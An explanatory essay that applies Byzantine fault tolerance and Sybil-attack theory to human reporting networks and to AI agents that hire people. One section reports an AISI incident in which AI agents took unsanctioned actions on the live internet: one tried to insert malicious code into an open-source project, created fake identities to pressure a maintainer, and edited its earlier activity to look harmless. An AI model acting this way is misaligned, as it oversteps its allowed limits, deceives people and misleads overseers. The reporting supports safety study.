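# Byzantine fault tolerance and Sybil attacks as models of corrupted reporting networks

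## Reporting networks and the agents who corrupt them

A reporting network is a group of people who supply information about events to a sponsor, a person or organisation that acts on the reports but cannot observe the events directly. Governments use such networks to follow foreign armies, newspapers to cover distant wars, and companies to learn what goes on in their branches. A reporter is any person or account that sends the sponsor information, and an operative is a person who acts or reports for the sponsor in secret. Sponsors pay or persuade these people, and then have to decide whom to believe. They usually do this by cross-checking, which means judging a report by comparing it with reports from other reporters.

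Cross-checking works well when reporters make mistakes independently. It works much less well when an opponent controls several of them, because he can make their reports agree, and the sponsor takes agreement as a sign of accuracy. Distributed computing, the study of how networked computers work together, has exact results on a problem of the same form. They cover how many false participants a system can tolerate and what happens when one adversary poses as many participants. These results are about machines, and how far they apply to people is open to argument.

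### Eleven reporters and a bridge

Suppose a sponsor needs to know whether a bridge is open but cannot look for itself. It asks eleven reporters who live nearby, some of whom may be false. In this report, n is the number of reporters, here 11, and f is the largest number that may be false. Seven reporters answer "open" and four answer "closed". The seven may be the false ones, and how the sponsor should interpret the answers depends a good deal on the kind of falsehood it faces.

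The four may be mistaken. Perhaps they looked at the wrong bridge, or passed it before the barrier went up. Honest mistakes have no common purpose, so asking more observers, or asking again an hour later, will usually correct them unless the mistakes share a cause. If all four heard the same rumour, their answers together count for about as much as one.

A fabricator invents reports for his own gain, not on behalf of an opponent. He lacks access and may never have gone near the river, so the useful test is whether he knows things that a person at the bridge would know. Fabricators who work separately also tend to contradict each other, but only when the question has many possible answers. Two who toss a coin to decide between "open" and "closed" will agree half the time, but they will probably give different answers if asked what crossed the bridge that morning.

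A doubled operative is harder. This is an operative who has come under an opponent's control while still appearing to serve the sponsor, and the opponent who decides what such reporters will say is the controller. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret article that the CIA released in 1994, draws the line against fabricators sharply: they work for themselves, so they are not agents of anybody and cannot be double agents. A double agent in Begoum's sense works secretly for two services and withholds significant information from one of them on the other's instructions. (Begoum's category is wider than the doubled operative, since it includes people whom an opponent sends over from the start.)

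Withholding is hard to test for. A doubled operative can truthfully report that the bridge is open and leave out the soldiers on the far bank, and ten other people who answer the same question will confirm what he said. He also has real access, so the test of access that exposes a fabricator won't expose him. A record of accurate reports doesn't help much either. Begoum says the controlling service often passes build-up material first, to raise the agent's standing before any deception begins.

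The sponsor might catch a doubled operative by checking reports against ground truth, meaning facts it can establish without relying on the reporters it is judging. An aerial photograph of the bridge would be enough, unless the controller had also arranged what the photograph shows.

The last possibility is that some of the eleven do not exist. An operative says he has recruited three friends in the town, and from then on he sends four reports instead of one. British-run double agents in the Second World War gave German intelligence many such invented sources. Questions about the bridge will not expose an invented reporter if the person writing his letters can see the bridge. The sponsor has to find out whether each name belongs to a separate person, and the content of the reports may hold no evidence about that.

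Computer scientists distinguish an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is the name or account under which the sponsor knows it. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities so that it counts as many sources. John Douceur showed how hard such attacks are to rule out where nobody vouches for identities. If five of the eleven names belong to one man, the sponsor believes it has eleven reporters when it has seven.

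### Silence, lies and worst cases

The computing results start from how components fail, and the mildest failure is a component that stops. If the eleven reporters can fail only by falling silent, any answer that arrives is true. The sponsor then needs just one answer, and can learn about the bridge even if the other ten reporters fail.

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may do anything, including lying selectively and colluding with other false components on a common plan. A single answer is very weak evidence, since it may come from a liar. But if at most five of the eleven components are false, and the honest ones all saw the bridge correctly, then at least six true answers arrive and the majority is right.

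This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds whatever the five choose to do. They can lie together, contradict each other, stay silent, or tell the truth for a year and then lie on the one day that matters. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on their habits or motives, such results appeal to people who worry about a clever opponent.

The guarantee depends on f, which is an assumption. If six reporters answer "open" and five answer "closed", either five are lying and the bridge is open, or six are lying and it is closed. The sponsor cannot tell which from the count, so it needs some other reason to believe that no more than five are lying.

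The number of corrupt reporters that a network can tolerate also depends on its structure. In the bridge example, every reporter speaks to one sponsor, who compares the reports. Much of the computing literature deals with networks that have no sponsor, where the participants must agree among themselves. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) made this problem famous with a story about a group of generals who have to reach a common decision, although some of them may be traitors. The generals' nationality has no bearing on the problem. Lamport later recalled that he had originally made them Albanian, and that he wanted a nationality that would offend no readers.

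Peers can be misled in a way that a sponsor, as a single listener, cannot, because a traitor can tell different peers different things. If he tells one general to attack and another to retreat, the loyal generals may act on different plans even though each reasoned sensibly from what he heard. They can compare the messages they received, but a traitor can also misreport what someone else told him.

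The general algorithm that Lamport and colleagues describe needs 3f + 1 participants to withstand f traitors. Three traitors therefore require ten generals and four require thirteen, so a group of eleven can withstand three. The same eleven people reporting to one honest sponsor can withstand five. The familiar rule that a system survives if fewer than a third of its members are false applies to peers. Secret operatives often do not know each other and report upward, so they seem closer to the sponsor's case.

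All of this assumes that the adversary fully controls a false reporter, which is a simplification and perhaps a large one. Begoum warns case officers against thinking of control as absolute, and notes that some captured wartime agents managed to signal to their own service that they were under duress.

### AI systems that hire, direct and pressure people

An AI system acts through software. It can read a database or send a payment, but it can learn whether a particular bridge is open only from a sensor, a website or a person. When its work has a physical part, it may need people to go and look. It is then an AI sponsor, in the same position that human sponsors have always been in.

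RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, already offers errands of this kind, such as inspecting a storefront or documenting an event. In December 2026 it claimed more than 787,000 profiles. The early jobs were not very serious. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported one offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another of $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing. The article described the platform as probably a gimmick.

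It is uncertain how much of the hiring AI systems do themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 came in through channels meant for software and 204 through the ordinary website. The number of automated postings could be lower or higher than 99, because a person can use a software channel and a program can drive a web browser. Workers could not rely on the platform's own label to tell the difference, since it marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. Twelve listings, at a median price of $10 a worker, were for what the paper classes as reconnaissance and verification, which are plainly reporting jobs. It is unclear how many of the listed jobs were done, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no record of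 any worker filling them.

Whoever posts the jobs often wants proof that the worker did them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the proof required in 779 listings from the end of May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman. Of these, 37.1 per cent required photographs, 30.9 per cent some proof of identity, and only 10.7 per cent proof of location. These requirements address different worries raised by the bridge example. A photograph helps show whether the worker had access, and proof of identity helps show whether he exists as a separate person. Neither would do much to guard against a worker who is real, is in the right place, and takes his orders from somebody else.

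YeckehZaare studied what listings asked for, not what workers sent back or whether anyone checked it. Only 72 of the listings were labeled as requests from an agent or bot, and those labels are unverified. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says that how to authenticate workers' evidence still needs research, and cautions that the early RentAHuman figures cannot yet support general claims about how common any of this is.

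There is better evidence that an AI system can manage people over months, because a company has been trying it publicly. Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and the job of running a shop in San Francisco. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), which relays the company's posts, reports that Luna advertised jobs and held about twenty video interviews with its camera off. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026).

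Luna later recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and the lateness went on for months. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, drawing on a report in TIME, adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a member of the lab's staff asked a question that the company's chief executive admitted was leading. News Anyway reports that in July another employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". Luna seems to have had the information it needed in both cases, but it failed to cross-check one statement against another.

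Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows how much such a system depends on the people on site. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of its manager, an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. The baristas were honest and had good reason to correct the mistake. Willison objects instead that suppliers and police officers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and he wants a human operator to review any action that affects outsiders.

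In the most troubling case, the AI system was itself the source of the false identities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

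In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. This was a small Sybil attack, in which one agent used several identities, and it failed against a person who could inspect the code without relying on the fake identities' claims. A sponsor asking about a distant bridge has nothing equivalent to inspect. The investigators also found the reverse, where several agents shared one identity because an agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents picked them up.

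AISI notes that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

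These cases establish that AI systems can recruit people and give them instructions, and that at least one has invented people to put pressure on a real person. None of them is close to a secret network of operatives. The shop and the café are publicised experiments with lawful contracts and human supervisors. RentAHuman's listings are public and mostly for single errands, and the AISI agent was deceiving a stranger and had no operatives to manage. No opponent is known to have turned any of the workers, so nobody has yet watched an AI sponsor try to find a doubled operative. Theory and the record of human sponsors are the only guides to how well it would do.

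There are five competing views of what that theory teaches: an honest majority is enough; agents can check one another; counting sources fails when anyone can create as many identities as they like; a few independent facts can outweigh a majority; and these models misdescribe human agents. Much of the disagreement is about three questions: whether an adversary captures part of a network or all of it, whether a hidden sponsor can tell separate people apart, and whether an AI system can weigh conflicting reports and verify some of them itself.

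## The view that an honest majority is enough

A sponsor that relies on thresholds decides the largest number of reporters that could be false, recruits enough others to outnumber them by the required margin, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. It does not try to identify the liars. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2010), a history of two systems her group built at MIT, Liskov describes the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals".

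The principle is attractive to anyone who runs secret operatives because it doesn't require them to learn which operative an opponent has turned, which they may never do. It also has an unusually firm foundation, because computer scientists have proved that certain numbers of participants are enough and that smaller numbers are not.

### What the generals have to achieve

Lamport and colleagues imagine several divisions of an army surrounding a city. Each general observes the enemy from his own position, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals should all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

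The obvious method is for every general to send his opinion to all the others and then take a majority vote. It fails because a traitor can send different opinions to different generals, who then count different sets of votes.

Lamport and colleagues therefore deal with one general's message at a time. The general who is sending is the commander, and the rest are his lieutenants. The Byzantine Generals Problem is to find a procedure that satisfies two conditions:

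1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

The generals take turns as commander, and each sends the order "use this as my opinion". If the procedure meets both conditions every time, all the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions, which includes every loyal general's real opinion. They then all choose the same plan by taking the majority opinion on the list.

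The conditions are quite weak when the commander is a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must still all take the same action, but it may be the one the traitor wanted.

### Why three generals cannot withstand one traitor

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 checks with Lieutenant 2, who says the commander told him to retreat, so either the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

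The liar may be Lieutenant 2, in which case the commander is loyal and condition 2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the liar may instead be the commander, who told one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both.

When the commander is the traitor, he can tell Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was to attack. By the same reasoning, he must obey the commander and retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks condition 1. Asking again doesn't help, since a traitor who lies consistently will give the same answers.

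Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this argument, although its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results about such procedures, and they cite their own earlier paper for a rigorous version.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. If one of the three were a traitor, he would control only two parts, which the procedure can withstand. The three generals could then withstand one traitor, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any group of 3f generals with f traitors among them, so withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

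Relaxing the demand for exact agreement makes no difference. Lamport and colleagues show that a procedure for getting three generals to attack within ten minutes of one another would also solve the original problem. The commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who received a time close to either hour would know what to do, and one who received a time in between could ask the other lieutenant.

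### Four generals and one traitor

A procedure that works does exist for four generals. Lamport later credited Shostak with the original four-participant algorithm and called Pease's extension of it to larger groups a remarkable tour de force. The version in the 1982 paper has two rounds and uses "oral messages", whose contents are entirely under the sender's control.

First, the commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then tells the other two what he received. Each now has three values, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and he obeys the majority. If a message doesn't arrive, he counts it as "retreat", and he also retreats if there is no majority.

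Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, while Lieutenant 3 claims the order was to retreat. The vote is two to one for attacking. Lieutenant 2 gets the same result. Lieutenant 3 can tell each of them something different, but he has only one vote in three.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. There is only one traitor, so all three lieutenants are loyal and each passes on what he heard. They all end up with two attacks and one retreat, so they attack. If the commander sends one "attack", one "retreat" and nothing to the third man, they treat the missing order as "retreat", count two retreats and withdraw together.

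With more traitors, the lieutenants can't rely on a single round of relaying. They treat each relayed message as a new order and run a shorter version of the procedure on it, leaving out the original commander. If the commander was a traitor, at most f − 1 traitors remain among the lieutenants, few enough that the shorter procedure gives the loyal lieutenants identical lists. If he was loyal, the loyal lieutenants are in the majority and the order he sent wins the vote.

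With this procedure, four generals need nine messages to settle one order. Ten generals who want to withstand three traitors need 3,609 if every message travels separately. Since each of the ten has an opinion to send, the total is more than 36,000. Lamport and colleagues say that generals could combine many of these messages, but the computer scientists Fischer and Lynch had shown that the f + 1 rounds are unavoidable. The procedure also requires everyone to talk to everyone else, which secret operatives usually have good reason to avoid.

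It also assumes that every message a general sends arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that he can tell when a message is missing. Knowing who sent a message helps here only if each general is one person with one name. Being able to notice a missing message matters a great deal for a sponsor.

### What signatures add

The limit of 3f + 1 arises because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander told him. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages. This requires that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature.

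With signatures, three generals can withstand one traitor. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 ignores any claim that there was one and attacks. If the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both then know from the contradictory signed orders that the commander is a traitor, and they follow the same rule, fixed in advance, such as retreating.

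A traitorous commander might sign a second order and have an accomplice show it to one loyal lieutenant at the last moment, too late for him to pass it on. To prevent this, each lieutenant adds his own signature before he forwards an order, and the exchange runs for f + 1 rounds. An order that arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of the commander and f lieutenants. Because the commander is one of the f traitors, at least one of those lieutenants is loyal, and he sent the order to everybody when he first received it.

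The signed procedure works for any number of traitors, but it guarantees only that the loyal generals agree on what each general said. Signatures stop a traitor from lying about other people's messages, but he can still lie about what he saw himself. If the generals take a vote and seven of the ten are traitors, the traitors win. Signed reports therefore would not let a sponsor withstand nine liars out of ten.

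A signature also proves only which key produced it, not that the key's holder is free or telling the truth. The key is the secret piece of data that its holder uses to sign. Liskov states that her system depends on the adversary not knowing the secret key of any honest participant. A controller who has both the operative and his key can send as many correctly signed reports as he wants. Lamport and colleagues come close to this case when they mention a working processor under the control of a hostile human. They want to stop it from forging other processors' signatures, but its own signature would still be valid.

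Signatures are more useful to a sponsor when reports pass through intermediaries. A false courier who carries five unsigned reports can rewrite all of them, which makes him as dangerous as five false reporters. If the reports are signed, he can only fail to deliver them.

### A sponsor who hears every reporter directly

A single honest sponsor has an easier problem than the generals because it has no peers to agree with. It is like a user who sends the same request to several computers and compares their outputs.

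In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) gives 2f + 1 as the number of computers needed in that situation. The bridge example followed the same rule, which holds for any sponsor whose honest reporters all see the fact correctly and answer. With only 2f reporters, f liars could produce a tie, and the sponsor would see the same tie if the truth were the opposite. Signatures can't lower this number, because the liars misreport their own observations.

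Schneider also explains why engineers might prefer a threshold to a statistical measure such as the average time between failures. A threshold makes explicit what must be true for the system to work, and it measures the strength of the arrangement separately from the quality of the parts. Byzantine failure is the weakest assumption a designer can make about how a part will fail.

Still, the sponsor needs some basis for choosing f. Schneider says that designers typically choose it from statistics on the reliability of their components, but a sponsor of secret operatives is unlikely to have comparable figures on betrayal.

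### What silence costs

The figure of 2f + 1 depends on hearing from the honest reporters in time. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a system for the Internet, where messages can be late or go missing. If a server has not replied, the user can't tell whether it is faulty or its reply is still on the way.

They show that this ambiguity brings back the higher number. Applied to a sponsor, the argument runs as follows:

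- Up to f of the n reporters may be false, and they may never answer. The sponsor therefore can't insist on more than n − f replies, or the liars could keep it waiting for ever.
- The f reporters who have not answered may all be honest but slow. In that case every one of the f liars is among those who did answer.
- The number of true replies is then n − f − f, or n − 2f. These have to outnumber the f false ones, so n − 2f > f, and therefore n > 3f.

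The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 3f + 1. The table gives both bounds for small numbers of liars.

| Liars to withstand (f) | Reporters needed if all honest ones answer in time (2f + 1) | Reporters needed if the sponsor must act on the first n − f replies (3f + 1) | Replies it then acts on | Fewest true replies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
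| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Eleven reporters can withstand five liars if all the honest ones answer. But if the sponsor has to act on the first n − f replies, allowing for five liars means acting on six answers, five of which may be false, and allowing for four means acting on seven, four of which may be false. Three is the most it can safely allow for, since at least five of the eight answers must then be true. This is the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem, fewer than a third, even though the sponsor is a single listener and no reporter can misquote another.

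Signatures don't help here either. Participants in Castro and Liskov's system sign their messages, but it still needs 3f + 1 of them because a signature can't help with a message that hasn't arrived. Lamport and colleagues' signed procedure avoided the problem by assuming that a general can tell when a message is missing, which they note requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. A sponsor whose honest reporters always met a deadline could ignore anyone who missed it and return to 2f + 1, but a person in hiding may miss a deadline for many innocent reasons.

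A sponsor that can wait is in a better position. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) divides the work of a system that tolerates f lying servers into two jobs. Putting requests in an agreed order takes 3f + 1 servers, but carrying them out in that order takes only 2f + 1, even on a network with no known limit on delays. The user waits for f + 1 matching replies. At most f of these can come from liars, and the honest servers will all answer eventually.

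So the higher figure applies to a sponsor that must decide before all the honest answers are in. How long a sponsor can wait depends on the question. It can wait weeks to learn if someone is building a bridge, but perhaps only an hour to learn if tanks are crossing it. The opponent may also be able to delay honest answers. Castro and Liskov allow for an adversary that can delay honest participants, though not indefinitely, and they observe that delaying a participant is generally easier than taking control of it. If two of five reporters are liars and the opponent can delay two of the honest ones until Wednesday, the liars will win a vote taken on Tuesday by two to one.

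Late messages can also lead an honest participant to back up a false answer. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe three servers, of which S1 is bad. All three store the value A. The user then replaces A with B. S1 and S2 confirm the change, but S3 never receives it. The user can't wait for S3, which might be the faulty one. Later the user asks for the stored value, and S2 misses the request. S1 falsely answers "A", and S3, which is honest but out of date, also answers "A", so the user receives two matching replies with the wrong value.

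Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), derive the minimum of 3f + 1 servers from this kind of case. If f of the n servers may be liars, a change may reach only n − f servers, and a later question may also reach only n − f. The two groups may have as few as n − 2f members in common, and f of those may be liars. At least one honest server has to be in both groups, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With four servers and one liar, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest.

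Systems built on these bounds work. Castro and Liskov's original file system ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard one with no protection. The 2002 version, with four or seven copies, ranged from 2 per cent faster to 24 per cent slower than ordinary systems. It also restored each copy at regular intervals, a step with no obvious equivalent for people. Because of these restorations, the limit of f applied to a short period, perhaps a few minutes, and any number of copies could fail over the system's lifetime.

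Castro and Liskov also say that their method depends on failures being independent. They recommend that each server have its own administrator and root password and run different software, and they say that replication is of little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. If a sponsor recruits eleven operatives through one intermediary, their failures are arguably not independent.

### When honest reporters make mistakes

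So far we have assumed that every honest reporter is right. Castro and Liskov's method requires this assumption, which is fair for computers that run the same program on the same input but poor for people looking at a bridge from a distance.

Lamport and colleagues discuss honest disagreement only briefly, arguing that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable when the generals are choosing a plan, but not when the question is one of fact, because one answer is wrong however many honest people believe it. If honest reporters are nearly evenly split about whether a bridge is open, a few liars can decide which answer wins.

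Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each honest reporter is right 80 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If all eleven are honest, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are. Writing C(11, k) for the number of ways to choose k reporters out of eleven, the probability is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11
≈ 0.0388 + 0.1107 + 0.2215 + 0.2953 + 0.2362 + 0.0859
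≈ 0.988.

A majority vote of eleven mediocre observers is therefore right 98.8 per cent of the time, and this accuracy is the main reason to cross-check reports.

Now let three of the eleven be liars who know the truth and agree to deny it. The correct answer still needs six votes, but they have to come from the eight honest reporters:

Σ C(8, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(8 − k), for k from 6 to 8
≈ 0.2936 + 0.3355 + 0.1678
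≈ 0.797.

The majority is now right 79.7 per cent of the time, about the same as one honest reporter on his own. With five liars, all six honest reporters must be right at once, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

0.8^6 ≈ 0.262.

The sponsor is wrong nearly three times in four, even though most of its reporters are honest and it has exactly the 2f + 1 reporters required. The next table gives the other cases and compares the vote with picking one of the eleven reporters at random and believing him.

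| Liars among eleven | Honest reporters | How often the majority is right | How often a reporter picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 79.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 7 | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 26.2% | 43.6% |

Voting is better than picking at random when there are up to four liars. With five, it is considerably worse, because the liars all vote the same way and a mistake by one honest voter gives them the majority.

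Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that the sponsor should recruit more people. If the sponsor adds ten honest reporters of the same quality and the number of liars stays at five, the majority of the twenty-one is right about 91.8 per cent of the time. Recruiting works as long as it reduces the liars' share of the network. In a very large network, the correct answer wins if the honest share multiplied by the honest reporters' accuracy is more than one half. At 80 per cent accuracy, liars must therefore make up less than 37.5 per cent of the network. At 75 per cent the limit is one third, and at 60 per cent it is one sixth.

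The sponsor therefore needs a majority of reporters who are both honest and correct, so it has to estimate how accurate the honest reporters are as well as how many reporters are false. These figures assume that reporters make mistakes independently, and errors with a common cause would change them substantially.

### The same input and a true input

Engineers can make a computer reliable by running the same calculation on several processors and taking a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues cautioned that this only works if all the sound processors start from the same input. That input usually comes from a single device. In their example of a missile defence system, the device might be a radar, and a faulty radar can send different readings to different processors.

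A solution to the Byzantine Generals Problem ensures only that all the non-faulty processors use the same reading. If that reading comes from a faulty radar, it may be meaningless. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" recommends using several radars where the input is important, and adds that the processors must still agree on what each radar sent.

Reporters, like the radars, are where information enters the system, and the generals' procedure protects it only after that. If the only scout who has seen a closed bridge reports that it is open, ten loyal generals can follow the procedure perfectly and all march to it.

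## The view that agents can check one another

Ten scouts who are guessing can outvote the one who has seen the bridge. If the sponsor knew that this scout was honest, it could believe him and ignore the other ten. Some computer scientists have therefore studied networks whose members report on each other, and asked whether a central party that reads all the reports can work out who is honest.

This is more ambitious than a vote, which settles one question. A sponsor that knew which reporters to trust could use that knowledge on later questions too.

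### Machines that test machines

The idea began with hardware. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, wanted a large digital system to be able to find its own faulty parts. Their model, which reached a journal in 1967, has four rules:

- Each unit tests certain others, in an arrangement that the designer fixes beforehand, and reports each of them as sound or faulty.
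- A sound unit always reports correctly.
- A faulty unit may report anything.
- A central party reads all the reports and knows that at most f units are faulty.

For a sponsor, the units are reporters and the tests are inspections, in which one reporter judges whether another is false.

Suppose five reporters stand in a circle and each inspects the next. The fifth says the first is false, the first says the second is false, and the others vouch for the next person. If there is at most one false reporter, it must be the first. If there may be two, the second could also be false, because a false reporter's accusation can still be true. The sponsor can still be sure about the first. Preparata and colleagues treat this as a separate and easier goal, in which the central party identifies at least one faulty unit, replaces it and tests again.

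Identifying every false member at once has stricter requirements. If up to f members may be false, the network needs at least 2f + 1 members, the same number as a vote, and at least f others must inspect each member. If a member has fewer than f inspectors, all of them could be false and the member could be false too, so their reports can't establish whether the member is honest. Eleven reporters, up to five of whom may be false, therefore need at least 55 inspections. A network of 1,001 with up to 500 false members needs more than half a million.

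Those two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they suffice if no two units test each other. Otherwise they can fall short. For example, suppose at most two of five reporters, A to E, are false. A, B and C all inspect each other, D and E inspect each other, and A also inspects D and E, so everyone has two inspectors. But if A is false, and D and E accuse each other, the sponsor cannot tell which of them is lying, because B and C inspected neither.

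### Two camps with the same story

No arrangement of inspections helps once there are as many false members as honest ones. Suppose ten people all inspect each other and five are false. The honest five vouch for each other and call the other five false, but the false five can do the same in reverse, so no one can tell from the reports alone which five are honest.

If the honest and false members are equal in number, swapping the two groups would leave every report unchanged, so the sponsor cannot tell which group is honest. If the false members are in the majority, some of them can act as the rival group while the rest give the same answers whichever group is honest, so the sponsor still cannot tell.

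One extra honest member can break a tie between honest and corrupt members. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) includes a puzzle about a factory with 100 machines, 51 of which work, that can test each other. If every machine tests all the others, each working machine gets at least 50 favourable results out of 99, and each broken one gets at least 51 unfavourable results. The majority result for each machine is therefore correct. This takes 9,900 tests, which may be fine for machines but is far too many for people.

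### Few inspections, widely spread

Alon and colleagues considered corruption in networks whose members audit one another, such as government agencies, banks or hospitals. They cut the number of inspections by requiring the centre to correctly classify almost everyone, rather than everyone.

For this the network has to be an expander. Roughly, that means each member may have only a few links, but no sizeable group is cut off from the rest. Alon and colleagues make this precise with a number δ (delta), a fraction below one eighth, and two requirements:

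- Any group of up to 2δn members has more neighbours outside the group than it has members.
- Any group of at least δn members has a link to any other group of at least n/4.

If n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the first requirement covers every group of up to 100 members, and the second means that any group of 50 has at least one link to any group of 250 others. Networks with randomly chosen links generally meet both requirements if each member has enough links. The number needed depends on δ and not on n, so each member of a large network needs no more inspections than each member of a smaller one.

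In such a network, a bare majority of honest members is enough. If 501 of the 1,000 members are honest, the sponsor can use the reports to classify more than 950 people correctly.

The proof begins by linking two members whenever each calls the other honest, and putting everyone connected by a chain of these links into one group. Each group must be entirely honest or entirely false, because an honest member never calls a false one honest.

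However the false members group themselves, they cannot break up the honest groups. Two linked honest members always vouch for each other, so honest members end up in separate groups only where no links connect them. An expander has so many links that this can happen to only a few members. If 600 of the 1,000 are honest, at least 550 of them must be in a single group. That is more than half the network, so the sponsor knows that the group is honest. The sponsor then believes everything the group reports about its neighbours, which leaves fewer than 50 people whose honesty is unknown.

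Sorting people into groups like this is quick and works whenever more than 550 are honest. With only 501 it may fail, because the main honest group could have as few as 451 members and the false members could form a rival group of about the same size. Alon and colleagues prove that only one of the two can be part of an honest majority that fits all the reports. Finding out which may require trying a huge number of combinations of the smaller groups. They show that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

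A few members will always remain in doubt. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) gives the example of two people whose neighbours are all false and who both report this. If one of the two is honest and the other false, the reports would look the same with their roles swapped.

Alweiss mainly studies what happens when honest inspectors sometimes make mistakes, a question that Alon and colleagues had left open. He assumes that the sponsor can question each inspector repeatedly, and that each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. If the honest members have a clear majority, the number of questions needs to grow only in proportion to n. If the two sides are almost equal, it has to grow somewhat faster, in proportion to n log n, because the false members can make the sides hard to distinguish by telling the truth exactly as often as honest members err.

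The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for people. An operative who has misjudged a colleague will usually give the same wrong answer if the sponsor asks again.

### A ring of 100

In a ring of 100 members, each member inspects the two people beside him. The controller takes over every tenth member, leaving ten arcs of nine honest members. The controlled members call both of their neighbours false. Each honest member vouches for his honest neighbours, and the member at each end of an arc correctly accuses the controlled member beside him.

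The controller also takes all nine members of one arc and has them behave like the people in the honest arcs. The ten arcs now look identical. The sponsor knows that up to 19 members may be false, so any one of the arcs could be the false one. The sponsor cannot name a single honest member with certainty, although 81 of the 100 are honest. A simple vote about the bridge would still easily give the right answer despite 19 liars if all the honest members had seen the bridge correctly.

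In larger rings, a smaller share of false members is enough. In a ring of 10,000, the controller can take every hundredth member and one of the 99-member arcs between them, which makes 199 false members, or about 2 per cent. Alon and colleagues prove that the same method works on any network that splits into small pieces when a few members are removed. This includes every large network that can be drawn on a flat sheet of paper without links crossing.

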